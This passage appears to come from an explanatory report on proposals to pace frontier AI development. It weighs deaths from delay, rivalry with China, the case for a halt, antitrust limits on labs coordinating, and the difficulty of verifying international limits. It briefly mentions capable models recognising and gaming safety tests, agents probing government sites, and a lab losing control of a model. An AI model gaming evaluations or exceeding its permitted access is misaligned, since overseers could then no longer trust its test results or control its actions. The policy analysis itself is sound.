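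The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which 1,134 AI company employees had signed in July, asks governments to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, so it doesn't choose a measure or a penalty. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more specifically as control over when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. The group has published a plan that puts international coordination first, but now says it may be better to start with rules inside the United States.

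| Proposal | What it would limit | How it would measure this | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | Dangerous training, use and release; the pace of the industry | Official or licensed tests, and embedded evaluators | A government agency able to block a model |
| OpenAI's essay | Capability relative to people | Whether people can monitor the model; perplexity | Not specified |
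| Hassabis's standards body | Models that fail common tests, if passing is compulsory | The body's own tests | The body, or a government behind it |
| Employees' letter | The pace of automated AI development | Tools that governments would help to develop | Governments, through international cooperation |

### The case against slowing down

Delay can lead to preventable deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each month of delay would lead to about 500,000 more deaths. These people matter as much as the possible victims of an AI catastrophe, and their deaths from disease are not speculative.

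On the same assumptions, a month's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about 0.006 percentage points, since 500,000 deaths is that share of the world's population. Someone who thinks the chance is several per cent will find this a low bar. But if labs spent the month waiting for a regulator's paperwork, the delay would lead to those deaths without reducing the risk.

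President Trump's objection is about China. In September he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he said (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The strongest form of this argument is that a US law would bind only American labs. If they halved their pace and Chinese labs kept theirs, a four-month lead would last eight months. After that, China, which American voters and courts can't restrain, would have the most powerful AI, and the United States would have lost its best means of defending itself.

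Amodei shares the fear, but he would pair regulation at home with tighter controls on chips, a block on China's remote use of foreign data centres, better security and a crackdown on distillation. If Chinese labs depend partly on copying, these measures would slow them too, and the lead would last longer than eight months. A large lead is also a reason to think the United States can be somewhat cautious without falling behind. But the controls would have to work during the slowdown, and Chinese labs have so far stayed within months of the frontier despite export controls.

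Siegler mentions a more cynical objection, that the leading labs want rules that block new competitors. Mandatory tests and evaluators cost a large company relatively little but could keep a new one out of the market. Rules that apply only above a high level of spending or capability would reduce this danger.

### The case for stopping

Other critics think pacing is far too weak. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues against building superintelligence or AI that matches people in every area, and for building powerful tools that remain under human control. He would enforce this largely through legal limits on the computing power used to train and run a model.

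On this view, slowing down helps only if someone uses the extra time to work out how to control a system much more intelligent than people. Otherwise, a lab that builds one in 2030 is in the same position as it would have been in 2028. Pacing also relies on tests to show when to stop, and more capable models are better at recognising and gaming tests. A mistake with such a system might be impossible to correct, so regulators couldn't learn from it as they do from plane crashes.

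Amodei replies that an extra year or two of alignment research on today's models could greatly reduce the risk. A halt would give up some of that research, along with AI's other benefits. Some supporters of a halt accept this and other drawbacks, including losing the American lead and exposing secrets to foreign inspectors, because they consider the alternative worse. A halt also needs wider participation than a slowdown, since a single country that ignored it could eventually pass everyone else.

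### Why the labs can't simply agree

Even if the leading labs all want to slow down, the law may prevent them from agreeing to do so among themselves. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The main US obstacle is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay better products looks much like a cartel's agreement to limit supply. Labs that made one could face criminal charges, and customers who sued successfully could recover three times their losses.

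Good intentions are a poor defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, which the society said would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that a group can't justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is harmful, because that is for Congress to decide. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument. Encouragement from the White House would not protect them either, because officials can't waive the law informally.

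There are good reasons for this strictness. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay equipment that reduced pollution. AI companies could likewise use a safety agreement to avoid spending money on safety or to keep prices high.

Each lab can still pause on its own, publish its safety methods and join its rivals in lobbying for a law. A public offer to pause if the others do is riskier, because regulators may treat it as an invitation to collude. Congress could exempt specific safety agreements from antitrust law. It could also impose the same waiting period on every lab, which would require no agreement between them.

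### Checking compliance abroad

An international limit would need a way to catch cheating. A limit on very large training runs would be much easier to check than some others, because such a run uses tens of thousands of advanced chips and as much electricity as a small city. Few companies make these chips, so governments could track where they go. Governments could also inspect large data centres and look for unexplained power use.

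Better algorithms would gradually undermine the monitoring of large data centres. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 11,000 in two years. At the 27-fold yearly gain that would double Anthropic's overall progress, it would take about 140, which would fit easily in an ordinary building. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller data centres, and would soon be inspecting thousands of ordinary businesses.

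Limits on how a lab uses a model are even harder to check. From outside, a data centre where AI agents are designing their successor looks the same as one where they are answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the lab's logs and code, similar to what embedded evaluators have at Anthropic. Neither the United States nor China is likely to give the other's inspectors that access. The two countries might accept equipment that confirms how a lab is using its chips without revealing the model, but each would have to trust that the other had not tampered with it.

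In September Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers, and Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents. Neither measure limits what a lab may build, and both depend on honest reporting. They could still help, because a government that learns how a foreign lab lost control of a model can check its own labs for the same weakness.
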